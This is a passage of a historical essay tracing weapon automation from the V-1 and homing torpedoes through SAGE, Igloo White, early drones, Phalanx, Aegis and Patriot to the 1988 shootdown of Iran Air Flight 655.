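The weapon was also unreliable. On the first night the Germans launched ten, of which five crashed almost at once and four reached England, according to *The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the British official history. By the end of the campaign, 2,419 of the 10,492 bombs launched had reached the London area. Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, reported in a 1948 despatch in The Gazette, the government's official journal, that V-1s still killed about 3,000 people in the first five weeks. He thought Londoners found this "intermittent drizzle of malignant robots" harder to bear than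 the heavier bombing of 1940.

The guns did badly at first, even though the bombs could not dodge. The bombs flew at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, too high for the light guns and so low that they crossed a heavy gun's field of fire before the crew could swing the barrel by hand. The gunners also had to avoid hitting their own side's fighters, which were chasing the same bombs at six miles a minute. Hill recorded many cases of guns firing on British fighters by mistake, and growing distrust between pilots and gunners.

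Hill separated the fighters from the guns. He barred fighters from the gun belt altogether from 17 July, and his gunners moved the whole belt to the coast, where they could fire freely out to sea. The gunners no longer had to tell a fighter from a flying bomb in a few seconds, because no fighter was supposed to be there. The SCR-584, the new electrical directors, proximity fuzes and faster-turning guns were arriving at about the same time.

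An appendix to the official history, *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, gives the results. The fractions come from bombs that guns shared with fighters or balloons.

| Period | Bombs the defences observed | Destroyed by guns | Guns' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June–15 July 1944 | 2,934 | 261⅓ | 9% |
| 16 July–5 September 1944 | 3,791 | 1,198½ | 32% |
| 16 September 1944–14 January 1945 | 638 | 331½ | 52% |
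| 3–29 March 1945 | 125 | 87 | 70% |

Mindell uses slightly different dates and finds a similar rise during the summer, from 10 to 34 per cent. Popular accounts describe a larger improvement. The National Interest's *Cruise Missile Defense 101* says the guns hit one bomb in six in the early weeks, using 2,500 shells per hit, and 60 to 80 per cent by August, using 100 shells per hit. The early figure is too high. It may come from Duncan Sandys, the chairman of the government's flying-bomb committee, who said that guns shot down 17 per cent of the bombs entering their belt in the first week after the move to the coast, and 74 per cent in the last week. Sandys's percentages leave out the bombs that never entered the belt, many of which fighters had already destroyed, so both his figures and the official 32 per cent can be correct. The shell counts are harder to check because the official table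 does not cover ammunition.

The improvement was real, but nobody can say how much of it came from automation. The guns had been moved, the gunners had permission to fire, and engineers from the Radiation Laboratory were going from battery to battery to tune the radars and train the crews. The V-1's flight also exactly matched the assumptions built into the M9, and the V-1 was easy to identify because it looked and behaved like nothing else in the sky. A piloted bomber was a much harder problem, as Wiener had found.

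### A bomb on a joystick

Germany also had a bomb that a person steered all the way down. A bomber released the Fritz X, an armour-piercing bomb with small wings, from about 6,000 metres. A flare in its tail let the bomb-aimer see it. He moved a joystick to keep the flare lined up with the ship below, and a radio transmitter sent his corrections to movable surfaces on the bomb's tail. Like the operator of Brennan's torpedo, he could still turn the weapon away from the wrong ship.

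On 9 September 1943, the day after Italy announced its armistice with the Allies, German aircraft hit the Italian battleship *Roma* with two of these bombs. The ship sank with more than 1,200 of its crew.

So that the bomb-aimer could steer the bomb, the bomber had to slow down and fly steadily until impact, within sight of the ship and often within range of its guns. Cloud or smoke could hide the target. Unlike the V-1, the bomb also depended on a radio link, and the Allies soon fitted ships with transmitters to jam it.

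The Americans tried radio control on whole aircraft. They packed bombers with explosives. A crew took off, switched on the radio control and parachuted out, and another aircraft then guided the bomber to its target. Joseph Kennedy Jr., the future president's elder brother, died in August 1944 when his bomber exploded early. Mindell notes that radar crews used the SCR-584 to track some of these aircraft.

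### Torpedoes that followed sound

Submarine crews also had to aim ahead of their targets, since a torpedo may take several minutes to reach a ship. A homing torpedo largely avoids the need to predict accurately where the ship will be, because it keeps turning toward the ship's current position.

The American Mark 24 torpedo, nicknamed Fido, was an early success. Aircraft dropped it on submarines that had just dived. It had four hydrophones, or underwater microphones, spaced around its body. A submarine's propellers make bubbles that hiss as they collapse. When the submarine was to the left, Fido's body partly blocked this noise from the right-hand hydrophone. A circuit compared the left and right signals and turned the rudder toward the louder side. When the signals were equal, the target was straight ahead. The upper and lower hydrophones controlled the torpedo's depth in the same way.

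After hitting the water, Fido went down to a set depth and circled until the propeller noise reached a certain level, then began to home. Its main safeguard was to stop homing and return to circling at depth if it rose above about 40 feet, because a propeller that shallow probably belonged to a surface ship, perhaps a friendly one. It could not recognise Allied submarines, whose safety depended entirely on the aircrew identifying them before dropping the weapon.

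Fido travelled at only about 12 knots. A submerged U-boat could not outrun it, but one on the surface could, and a captain who knew how it worked might have stopped his engines. The US Navy therefore kept it secret and called it a mine. Fido sank its first U-boats in May 1943. A 1946 US Navy study counted 340 dropped in 264 attacks during the war. The 204 attacks on submarines sank 37 and damaged 18.

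The German T5 torpedo, or *Zaunkönig* (wren), was designed to sink the warships escorting convoys. It had two hydrophones in its nose, ran at about 24 knots and steered only left and right. It ran straight for 400 metres before it began to home, because the loudest propellers nearby at launch might be those of the U-boat that had fired it. U-boat crews had orders to dive to 60 metres after firing and keep silent. Some historians have blamed the loss of two U-boats on their own T5s, though without proof.

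A crew hiding in the depths could not see what its torpedo hit. When U-boats first used the T5 in force, against two Atlantic convoys in September 1943, their crews listened for explosions and claimed about a dozen escorts, but they had sunk three and wrecked a fourth. The usual estimate is that about 640 T5s fired over the whole war sank 45 ships.

The Allies responded within weeks with a noisemaker called Foxer, a set of metal pipes that clattered as a ship towed them well behind it. The T5 steered toward the noise instead of the ship. The pipes also drowned out the escort's equipment for detecting submarines, so captains disliked using them.

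Crews normally launched both torpedoes at a vessel they had already found and chosen, which makes these weapons semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's modern definition. But after launch, each torpedo steered toward whatever was making the right noise. If a second ship came close enough, the T5 could turn toward it, and the captain who had chosen the target would not know.

### Wiener's refusal

After the war, a researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked Wiener for a copy of his wartime paper on prediction. Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, a letter that the *Atlantic Monthly* published that January.

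Scientists had traditionally shared information with anyone who seriously asked for it. Wiener argued that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had changed this, because sharing information could now have the gravest consequences. He thought that telling people about a weapon made it "practically certain" that someone would use it, and that the scientists who built the atomic bomb had given unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He also objected to military secrecy, because he thought it would make scientists irresponsible and eventually destroy science. He was willing to censor his own ideas but would not accept censorship in which he had no part.

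He objected to guided missiles in particular, arguing that their only practical use was "to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately" and that they gave civilians at home no protection. This fairly describes the V-1, but not Fido or the Fritz X, which people aimed at warships. The same kind of engineering had also helped to defend London.

Wiener had not always felt this way. Early in the war he had proposed filling anti-aircraft shells with inflammable gas and setting fire to forests and grain crops, as Mindell found in Wiener's papers. Mindell suspects that disappointment over the predictor helped change Wiener's mind, but Wiener's biographer Pesi Masani disagrees.

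The refusal had little practical effect, as Wiener knew. The paper belonged to the government, so the researcher could ask for it there, and Wiener called his own protest *pro forma*. In *Pure Science*, an article in an American Trotskyist weekly, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and thought Wiener's critics were less moral but more logical than Wiener. The paper came out as a book in 1949, and engineers built on its methods for decades, often for the military.

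## Air defence computers and remotely piloted aircraft, 1950–1975

The M9 director aimed one battery of guns at one aircraft. By the early 1950s the US Air Force was preparing for an attack by hundreds of nuclear-armed Soviet bombers, possibly from several directions at once, but its methods had barely changed since the war. Controllers worked with slide rules and marked each aircraft's path in grease pencil on a Plexiglas board. Engineers at MIT proposed giving this work to digital computers, which led to the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a network of radars, computers and weapons that began operating in 1958.

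### A computer for a continent

SAGE divided the United States into sectors, each with its own direction centre. *Sage*, a paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington that visitors to the centres received, describes a pair of identical computers, one working and one on standby, that filled a whole floor of each centre. The working memory held 8,192 words, about 32 kilobytes, so the computer had to keep fetching pieces of its 75,000-instruction program from magnetic drums.

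Radars sent the positions of their echoes down telephone lines as coded pulses, and the computer put them all on one map. It then matched echoes that came from the same aircraft. In outline, it used an aircraft's last position and velocity to calculate where the aircraft should be now, and looked for a new echo near that point. A chain of matched echoes made a track, which the computer could use to predict where an interceptor would meet the bomber. This was the gunner's problem of lead, extended over hundreds of miles.

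More than a hundred officers and airmen worked in each centre, most of them at screens that the computer redrew every two and a half seconds. An operator pointed a light gun at a blip and labelled it, for example, as friendly or pending. About 600 civilian flights approached the continent every day, and controllers treated any aircraft that kept to its flight plan as peaceful. If an aircraft strayed too far from its plan, they tried to reach it by radio, and if that failed they sent up an interceptor pilot to inspect it.

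People also decided which weapons to send. Everett and colleagues describe identifying aircraft and committing weapons as "tactical judgments" that required an operator. But the computer could reject an operator's instruction, and a small second screen then showed why.

Once an operator had committed a weapon, machines did much of the steering. Controllers could still direct pilots toward a bomber by voice, but the computer also sent guidance by radio straight to interceptors and to the Bomarc, a pilotless missile that could carry a nuclear warhead. An operator chose the target bomber, the computer on the ground steered the Bomarc most of the way, and the missile's own radar guided it over the last stretch. The Bomarc fits the Pentagon's modern definition of a semi-autonomous weapon.

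### What the exercises showed

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), a joint headquarters of the United States and Canada, tested the network in three large exercises called Sky Shield. For the second, in October 1961, the two governments grounded civil aircraft for 12 hours while American and British bombers simulated a Soviet attack.

The results stayed secret until 1997. According to Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test*, nearly half of the low-flying bombers escaped detection. Of those detected, 40 per cent then escaped tracking by changing height or formation. SAGE tracked less than a third of the distance that aircraft flew within radar coverage. The attackers also dropped chaff, thin metal-coated strands that fill a radar screen with false echoes, and operators had to go back to tracking by hand. In all, the defenders would have intercepted at most a quarter of the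 bombers.

General Laurence Kuter, who commanded NORAD, warned that safety rules and the absence of simulated nuclear explosions had distorted the exercise results. They had, but some of the distortions made SAGE look better than it was. A real attack would probably have destroyed some of the direction centres, and NORAD acknowledged that real attackers would have flown lower. Even so, the US bomber force still treated air defences as a threat after the exercises. Johnson (2025), in *Operation Sky Shield*, finds that the exercises exposed weaknesses in the force's own tactics. The force began sending bombers in singly at low altitude and cancelled plans for new high-altitude bombers.

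The historian Paul Edwards wrote that SAGE "would not have worked", that an enemy could easily have jammed it, and that the Air Force fudged its tests to hide this. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, thinks Edwards got some facts wrong but accepts the general criticism. Les Earnest, an engineer on the project, has also called SAGE useless against jamming. An enthusiast's web page, *Effectiveness Controversy*, complains that Earnest never gives specifics. It guesses that the problem was the automatic unit that picked the echoes out of the radar signal, since a trained person might have been better at seeing through the interference.

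The Air Force planned 46 SAGE direction centres in 1955 and built 22. It had already closed five by the time the last one opened in 1963. The Soviet Union had invested in ballistic missiles, which SAGE could not stop and which could easily have destroyed its centres.

### Listening for trucks in Laos

In Vietnam the Americans needed to find trucks that moved at night under trees, which were harder to detect than bombers that radar could see over the Arctic. North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of roads and paths through Laos. Because Laos was officially neutral, the United States could not send large numbers of ground troops there to stop the traffic, as the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White* explains.

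In 1966 a group of university scientists known as the Jasons proposed a barrier of sensors and mines to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary. General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam, called it "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical". The part that survived, code-named Igloo White, was a network of sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail that began operating in late 1967.

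Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) puts the number of sensors at about 20,000. Aircraft dropped most of them. Acoustic sensors, adapted from the Navy's submarine-hunting buoys, hung in the treetops from camouflaged parachutes and picked up engines and voices. Seismic sensors buried themselves in the ground like darts and detected vibrations, leaving an antenna that looked like weeds above the surface. Crews dropped them in strings of five or six, hoping three would survive.

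The sensors' signals were too weak to reach the computer centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them. The computers held a map of the known roads and each sensor's position. If a truck set off one sensor and then, 60 seconds later, another one 300 metres down the road, it was moving at 5 metres a second and would reach a crossroads 6 kilometres further on in 20 minutes.

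At first the centre only passed such predictions to an airborne command post, which decided whether to send aircraft. From November 1968 its own controllers could call in some of the strikes, according to Nalty's official Air Force history, *The War against Trucks* (2005). In a technique called Commando Bolt, aircraft bombed map coordinates at night based on the sensor signals. According to Science for the People, on a typical bombing mission of the time the pilot entered the target's coordinates and an onboard computer steered the plane and dropped the bombs.

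Igloo White was an early decision-support system, which finds or proposes targets for people to approve. Sensors detected traffic, an analyst judged what it was, and a controller chose whether to attack, all without anyone having to see a truck. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that "we never actually 'see' the trucks as point targets", and that aircraft therefore spread their bombs over the whole zone where the trucks were expected to be.

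This made identification the weakest step. Wind, thunder and frogs set off the seismic sensors. Lightning set off a later type designed to detect trucks by their engine ignition. North Vietnamese soldiers drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees to fool sensors that detected people by scent. Ground vibrations also could not show whether a driver was a soldier. American commanders relied on the assumption that civilians had left the area, and even Nalty writes only that Laotians loyal to their government had "presumably fled".

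### Trucks that nobody could count

The Seventh Air Force, which ran the bombing, reported destroying or damaging 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in 1969–70 and about 20,000 in 1970–71. Staff of a Senate subcommittee noted that the last figure greatly exceeded the number of trucks that the US embassy believed North Vietnam had. They said that even Air Force officers usually discounted the claims by about 30 per cent. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent, a reduction that Air & Space Forces Magazine calls arbitrary.

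The claims were hard to check because the evidence was in a jungle full of anti-aircraft guns. The AC-130 gunship, a transport plane with heavy guns in its side, received credit for 12,741 of the trucks in 1970–71. Crews tried to record their attacks on videotape, but fires and explosions blinded the cameras, and analysts could confirm at most half of the hits. A hit did not always destroy the truck. The North Vietnamese sometimes put cans of fuel in old wrecks so that they would burn convincingly when attacked.

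The gunships found most of their targets with their own sensors, so the totals provide little evidence about Igloo White itself. Commando Bolt is a better test, because its crews used the sensor data to decide where to bomb. An Air Force general named Slay doubted that anyone could prove "we killed a single truck" with Commando Bolt.

Officers who had been there disagreed about whether to believe the claims. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, insisted that his crews counted a truck only if it blew up or burned. The commander of another unit thought the airborne spotters were "telling commanders what they want to hear".

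The best defence of the claims comes from an Air Force historian, Eduard Mark, who found that North Vietnam imported roughly as many trucks as the Air Force said it had destroyed. Mark says only that this keeps the claims from being absurd, and it is weak support even for that, because armies also import trucks before an offensive. Nalty notes that North Vietnam's total imports nearly tripled in 1971, far exceeding what it needed to replace losses on the trail, and that it invaded the South the following March.

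Estimates of how much cargo got past the bombing, which Nalty collects, differ even more widely.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Seventh Air Force, 1971 | Cargo entering Laos, 1970–71 dry season | About 12% |
| General William Momyer, its former commander | The same season | About 25% |
| Thomas Thayer, Pentagon analyst | Cargo sent down the trail over the whole campaign | More than two-thirds |
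| General George Keegan, its intelligence chief in 1968–69 | North Vietnamese supplies generally | 85% or more |

The invasion of South Vietnam in March 1972 showed that the sensors had failed to detect tanks coming down the Ho Chi Minh Trail. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, told his commander that the estimates had been wrong because they assumed the sensors covered the whole road network, when they covered only the roads the Americans already knew about. The system had cost $1.68 billion to set up and roughly $200 million a year to run.

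### A drone with a pilot in it

The relay aircraft carried crews of up to 22 people within reach of North Vietnamese missiles, and the Air Force wanted a cheaper replacement. It fitted a small business plane, the Beechcraft Debonair, with radio control and called it the QU-22. A pilot took off and flew the plane to its station, where a controller on the ground steered it in circles. The pilot stayed aboard because the aircraft would otherwise have been lost if the radio link failed. One navigator remembered that a typical QU-22 pilot brought a blanket, a gallon of coffee and *War and Peace*.

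The engine kept failing, and the radio guidance failed twice during tests of the second model. In March 1971 the Air Force dropped the remote control, which needed about 46 people and $463,000 a year to operate and maintain. The pilots had wanted to keep it because they flew so high that a fault in the oxygen supply could knock them out, and the controller might then have brought them home.

Pilotless reconnaissance went much better. The Ryan company's Firebee was a small jet that began as a gunnery target. From 1964 the Air Force sent camera-carrying versions over China and North Vietnam. A C-130 transport carried the Firebee under its wing and released it. The drone then followed a preprogrammed route, which a controller in the transport could correct. It came down by parachute, and a helicopter tried to catch the parachute in mid-air. By 1975 the Air Force had flown more than 3,400 of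 these missions in Southeast Asia.

The Firebee's main political attraction was that it had no pilot to capture. According to *The Robot Air Force*, an article from the 1970s, China announced in November 1964 that it had shot one down, but this did not cause a crisis like the one in 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane and put its pilot on trial. During President Nixon's visit to China, the Air Force suspended piloted spy flights there but continued the pilotless ones.

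Some engineers wanted to arm the Firebee. Early in 1971, a Firebee with a remote flight control system fought a mock dogfight against a Navy F-4 Phantom over the Pacific. It could turn more tightly than the Phantom because it had no pilot who might black out. That December, in California, an operator watching through a television camera in a Firebee's nose fired a guided missile from the aircraft and hit an old radar van. The Air Force hoped to use such aircraft against air defence sites, which were the most dangerous targets for a pilot.

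The armed Firebee never entered service. *Science for the People* reported that one was believed to have flown in combat in 1972, but later accounts do not support this. The usual explanations for why it was not adopted are practical: the war and its funding were ending, each Firebee needed a large aircraft to launch it and a helicopter to recover it, and Soviet forces in Europe would probably have jammed its radio link. Piloted aircraft were also already hitting difficult targets with the new laser-guided bombs.

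### Two forecasts of remote war

By October 1969 Westmoreland was the Army's chief of staff and had become enthusiastic about sensors. Their success in tracking the enemy around the besieged base at Khe Sanh the year before may have changed his mind. In a speech to the Association of the United States Army, he predicted that data links and computers would find, track and target an enemy almost instantly, that the first shot would be nearly certain to kill, and that armies would need fewer soldiers to hold an opponent in place. He thought this automated battlefield was no more than ten years away.

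In January 1973 *Science for the People*, a magazine of left-wing American scientists, published an essay by a group called New England Action Research. The group believed such promises and found them terrifying. It expected "remote war" to replace the air war in Indochina.

The essay argues that an aircraft without a human on board could be small, cheap and violently manoeuvrable. A computer would handle routine flying, so one pilot could direct five aircraft. Radio delay would hardly matter, because a signal could travel a quarter of the way round the earth and back in roughly a sixteenth of a second. The essay concludes that a single base could control aircraft over half the globe. It mentions satellite links but does not account for the longer signal path. The round trip through a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, takes about half a second.

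The essay's cost figures are also shaky. It gives an armed Firebee's price as $400,000, a tenth of a Phantom's, and says that destroying a target with one would also cost a tenth as much. But the Firebee carried only a tenth of the bombs, so the price per bomb carried was the same. Any saving would have to come from something else, such as fewer losses or better aim, and the essay does not explain what. It then estimates that a whole remote war would cost a hundredth as much as the air war, hundreds of millions of dollars instead of tens of billions.

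The essay's political argument depends on that number. It argues that Congress restrains wars by controlling the money, but does not really control sums as small as a few hundred million dollars. Casualties and prisoners turn voters against a war, and the American side would have none, because "toys have no mothers or wives to protest their loss". A few thousand "television warriors" could keep a secret better than hundreds of thousands of troops, and the military had already bombed Laos for years without Congress knowing. With no pilots to lose, the military could fight wherever it liked and the public would hear only rumours.

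Shooting down a piloted spy plane causes an international incident, which makes both sides more careful, but shooting down a drone does not. If two countries both had armed drones, the essay argues, each would probe the other more and more aggressively, then arm its probes in self-defence, until nobody could tell peace from war.

Congress was less helpless than the essay had suggested, at least at first, and cut off money for American combat throughout Indochina from August 1973. But that war was expensive and unpopular, and the essay was about cheap wars. When armed drones became common thirty years later, the essay's forecast about casualties at home was much more accurate than its forecast about pilots, since each Predator needed a crew of two.

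The magazine's editors disagreed with the essay and printed a reply beneath it. They thought remote war was a sign of weakness, because the government was turning to machines after the public and its own soldiers had stopped supporting the war. They did not expect it to be cheap, since new weapons are usually added to the budget without replacing old ones. They also doubted that sensors could find everyone. They wrote that results in battle had always fallen well short of results in tests, and that the bombing in Indochina had become more indiscriminate since the sensors arrived.

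On that last point, the editors were closer to the truth than either General Westmoreland or the essay. Westmoreland promised a battlefield where nobody could hide, and the essay warned of one, but the year before the essay appeared, a column of tanks had driven the length of the most heavily monitored road network in the world without setting off an alarm. The essay also considered jamming, and answered that an aircraft that lost its link could fly itself home. That would save the aircraft, but effective jamming would still have stopped the attack.

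## Weapons allowed to choose and fire, and the accidents of 1988 and 2003

An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last 1,500 metres to its target in five seconds. A sailor who needs two seconds to read a warning and press a button uses 40 per cent of that time. From 1980 onward, the US Navy and Army therefore fielded defences that could choose a target and fire while a person only watched. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for a Stockholm peace research institute, found that most weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were still defences of this kind.

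### The Phalanx gun

The Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun that shares a mount with two radars and a computer. The ship supplies little more than electricity and cooling water, so the gun can keep working after a hit knocks out the ship's main radars.

The first radar searches for contacts and measures their distance, direction, height and speed. The computer then checks whether each contact is coming closer, whether it is heading for the ship or could still turn and hit it, and whether its speed falls between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust. If a contact meets all three conditions, the mount swings toward it, and at about 8 kilometres the second radar, which has a much narrower beam, begins to track it. At about 2 kilometres the system either opens fire or recommends firing and waits for the operator, depending on how the crew has set it.

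The gun has to open fire at about that distance because its shells take time to reach the missile. They leave the barrel at 1,100 metres a second and, ignoring air resistance, take 1.4 seconds to travel 1,500 metres. The missile flies about 400 metres in that time, so to hit it 1,500 metres out, the gun must start firing when the missile is still 1,900 metres away. Later versions of the gun fire 75 shells a second, or about 375 in five seconds.

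The wartime M9 director calculated where to aim but could not measure where its shells went. The Phalanx radar tracks the outgoing shells as well as the missile. The computer measures the gap between them and shifts the aim to close it. The gun stops when the operator intervenes or when the contact no longer passes the tests, for example because it has broken up.

All of these tests concern movement, and the gun does not use identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a radio on an aircraft answers a coded query. It can therefore fire at anything that moves like a missile. In an exercise in October 1989, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell. Shells struck the bridge of another ship, USS Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. During the Gulf War of 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff to confuse an incoming missile. A Phalanx on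 a nearby frigate, running in an automatic mode, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with four rounds, but nobody was hurt.

Leaving the Phalanx gun on standby could be worse. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake. The crew did not expect an attack and had not switched the gun to an active mode. The missiles killed 37 sailors.

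### Aegis and Patriot

Aegis, which entered service in 1983, defends a whole group of ships. It combines a powerful radar, computers and long-range missiles, and can follow many aircraft at once. The crew can write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, that describe a threat by features such as speed, height, direction and IFF reply.

Published lists of the Aegis modes differ, but they all range from close human control to automatic fire. Scharre describes four modes in *Army of None*. In the first three, called Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM, the computer does progressively more of the preparation, but a person must still approve the shot. In the fourth, Auto-Special, the ship fires at any contact that fits an active rule unless the crew stops it.

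The Army's Patriot, fielded in 1984, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the origins of the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars*. He once asked an engineer at the main contractor where its rules came from. The engineer said they were adapted from Safeguard, a short-lived American system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

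Safeguard needed only a go-ahead, and its computer then ran the battle. That made sense in a nuclear war, when almost anything that high would be a warhead. Patriot covers lower airspace, which is full of friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley calls its rules "brittle", meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous cases badly, and complains that operators had few points at which they could influence the automatic mode. The Army initially told crews not to use that mode.

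Ballistic missiles fall too fast for an operator to manage each step, so in 1991 Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley thinks the Army was too pleased with the system after the war. The Army kept relying on automatic mode while cutting its crews' training and experience.

In the Army's worst Patriot failure of that war, the system did not fire at a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military software accidents, traces this to a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, which it could not store exactly. After 100 hours its clock was wrong by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked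 for it in the wrong place. Engineers knew of the fault and had written a correction, but they had not hurried to install it because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

### Weapons sent to search

A gun on a ship attacks only what comes toward it, but in the same years engineers were building weapons that waited or searched for their own targets, far from the people who had launched them.

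The CAPTOR mine sat in deep water until it detected the sound of a submarine. Its electronics screened out surface ships by their sound, and it might release its torpedo weeks after the crew that laid it had left.

The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the US Navy fielded in the 1980s, had to search for its target because it flew so far. It could attack ships more than 400 kilometres away, well beyond the horizon of the ship that fired it, so the crew had to rely on a reported sighting, for example from an aircraft. The target also kept moving while the missile flew.

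Suppose the target can make 30 knots, or 55.6 kilometres an hour, and the missile takes half an hour to arrive. The target can then be up to 27.8 kilometres from where it was at launch, in any direction:

possible area = π × (speed × time)² = π × 27.8² ≈ 2,400 square kilometres

Because the time is squared, doubling the delay quadruples the area. The delay includes time before launch, so a half-hour-old sighting followed by a half-hour flight makes a delay of an hour. The last column of the table assumes one other ship for every 500 square kilometres of sea.

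| Time since the sighting | Farthest the target can have gone | Area it could be in | Other ships in that area, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.6 km | 67 sq km | 0.1 |
| 15 minutes | 13.9 km | 610 sq km | 1.2 |
| 30 minutes | 27.8 km | 2,400 sq km | 5 |
| 60 minutes | 55.6 km | 9,700 sq km | 19 |

After five minutes the target is probably alone. After half an hour about five other ships are nearby, and a missile that attacked the first ship it found would have roughly one chance in six of hitting the right one. After an hour the chance falls to about one in twenty. The real odds were better, because the crew might know the target's heading and the missile could detect a warship's radar signals, but it could not tell which country a ship belonged to. The Navy never fired the missile in combat and withdrew it in the 1990s, by most accounts partly because it might hit the wrong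 ship.

The Israeli Harpy, the loitering munition that dives on radars, avoids some of this difficulty. Many land radars stay in one place for hours and can be detected by their transmissions. The Harpy's sensor can match a signal to a list of enemy radar types, but the signal does not show whether the radar is in an empty field or on a hospital roof.

LOCAAS, an American project of the 1990s and early 2000s, was more ambitious. It was a small jet-powered weapon that would fly over a battlefield for about half an hour, scan the ground with a laser to build three-dimensional images of vehicles, and compare them with stored shapes. The Air Force tested it but never fielded it. Tanks are much harder to recognise than radars. Software for recognising targets had existed since the 1970s, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found that in 2017 its performance still dropped quickly in bad weather or cluttered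 surroundings. Loitering weapons were still the only offensive type they knew of that could select and attack targets on their own, and people set the area, the flying time and the kind of target beforehand.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian coast, for a short flight to Dubai. About seven minutes later the Vincennes shot it down and killed all 290 people on board.

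Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), could compare the crew's memories with the ship's computer tapes. But the tapes did not cover the consoles of the captain, Will Rogers, and two of his senior officers, so nobody can reconstruct what those three had called up on their screens.

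The crew had reasons to expect an attack. After the Stark disaster, new rules had made clear that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, and intelligence reports warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. The airliner was also 27 minutes late.

The Vincennes picked up the aircraft at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Its IFF radio was sending a Mode III code, which civilian and military aircraft both use. But the identification operator also saw a code in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, and the crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s.

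Fogarty attributed the code to a different aircraft. The operator had selected the airliner on his screen soon after take-off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the device that read IFF codes kept picking up codes from the area around the airport until someone adjusted it by hand. A military plane on the ground there probably sent the code, and that day's weather could have carried the signal unusually far. The main computer never attached a Mode II code to the airliner, but the operator announced a possible F-14, and someone else typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screen.

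Rogers told his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Admiral Less agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. He was in Bahrain and had no data link to check the report. Around then, an officer who had noticed the aircraft slowly climbing jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

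The American ships sent four warnings on the civilian emergency frequency. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to be listening. He also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

Rogers held his fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He was also still fighting the gunboats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the Vincennes turned so sharply at 30 knots to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. Over the last 15 miles, a petty officer repeatedly reported, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending.

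| | Aegis data | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code | Mode III only | Mode II, linked to F-14s |
| Height just before launch | Over 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Course | Steady, inside its 20-mile-wide airway | Turning to attack |

The officer advising Rogers on air defence had a small display in front of him showing the aircraft's correct height. He did not look at it, and passed on the report that the aircraft was diving. He told the inquiry that he "had no reason to doubt" his colleagues. Rogers turned the firing key, and the ship launched two missiles when the airliner was 10 miles away.

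A human was in the loop throughout. Less approved the shot, Rogers ordered it and a missile operator pressed the last button. The only Phalanx still working on the ship was in automatic mode, but the crew had set it to "hold fire".

Nobody has fully explained the reports of a dive. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer either read out the shrinking distance, which others took for the altitude, or confused the two numbers himself. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously bend new information to fit what they already believe. Several people remembered a figure of 7,800 feet, which was the airliner's actual altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

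Some later analysts have proposed another cause. The airliner first appeared under track number 4474, which the system then changed to 4131. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474 and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later wrongly gave for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out the possibility that two aircraft had carried the same track number at once, but an operator could still have called up the airliner's old number.

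Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who ran US Central Command, thought the last one "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft was closing on a ship in battle and not answering. Crist gave the air defence officer a letter of censure, but the defense secretary had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

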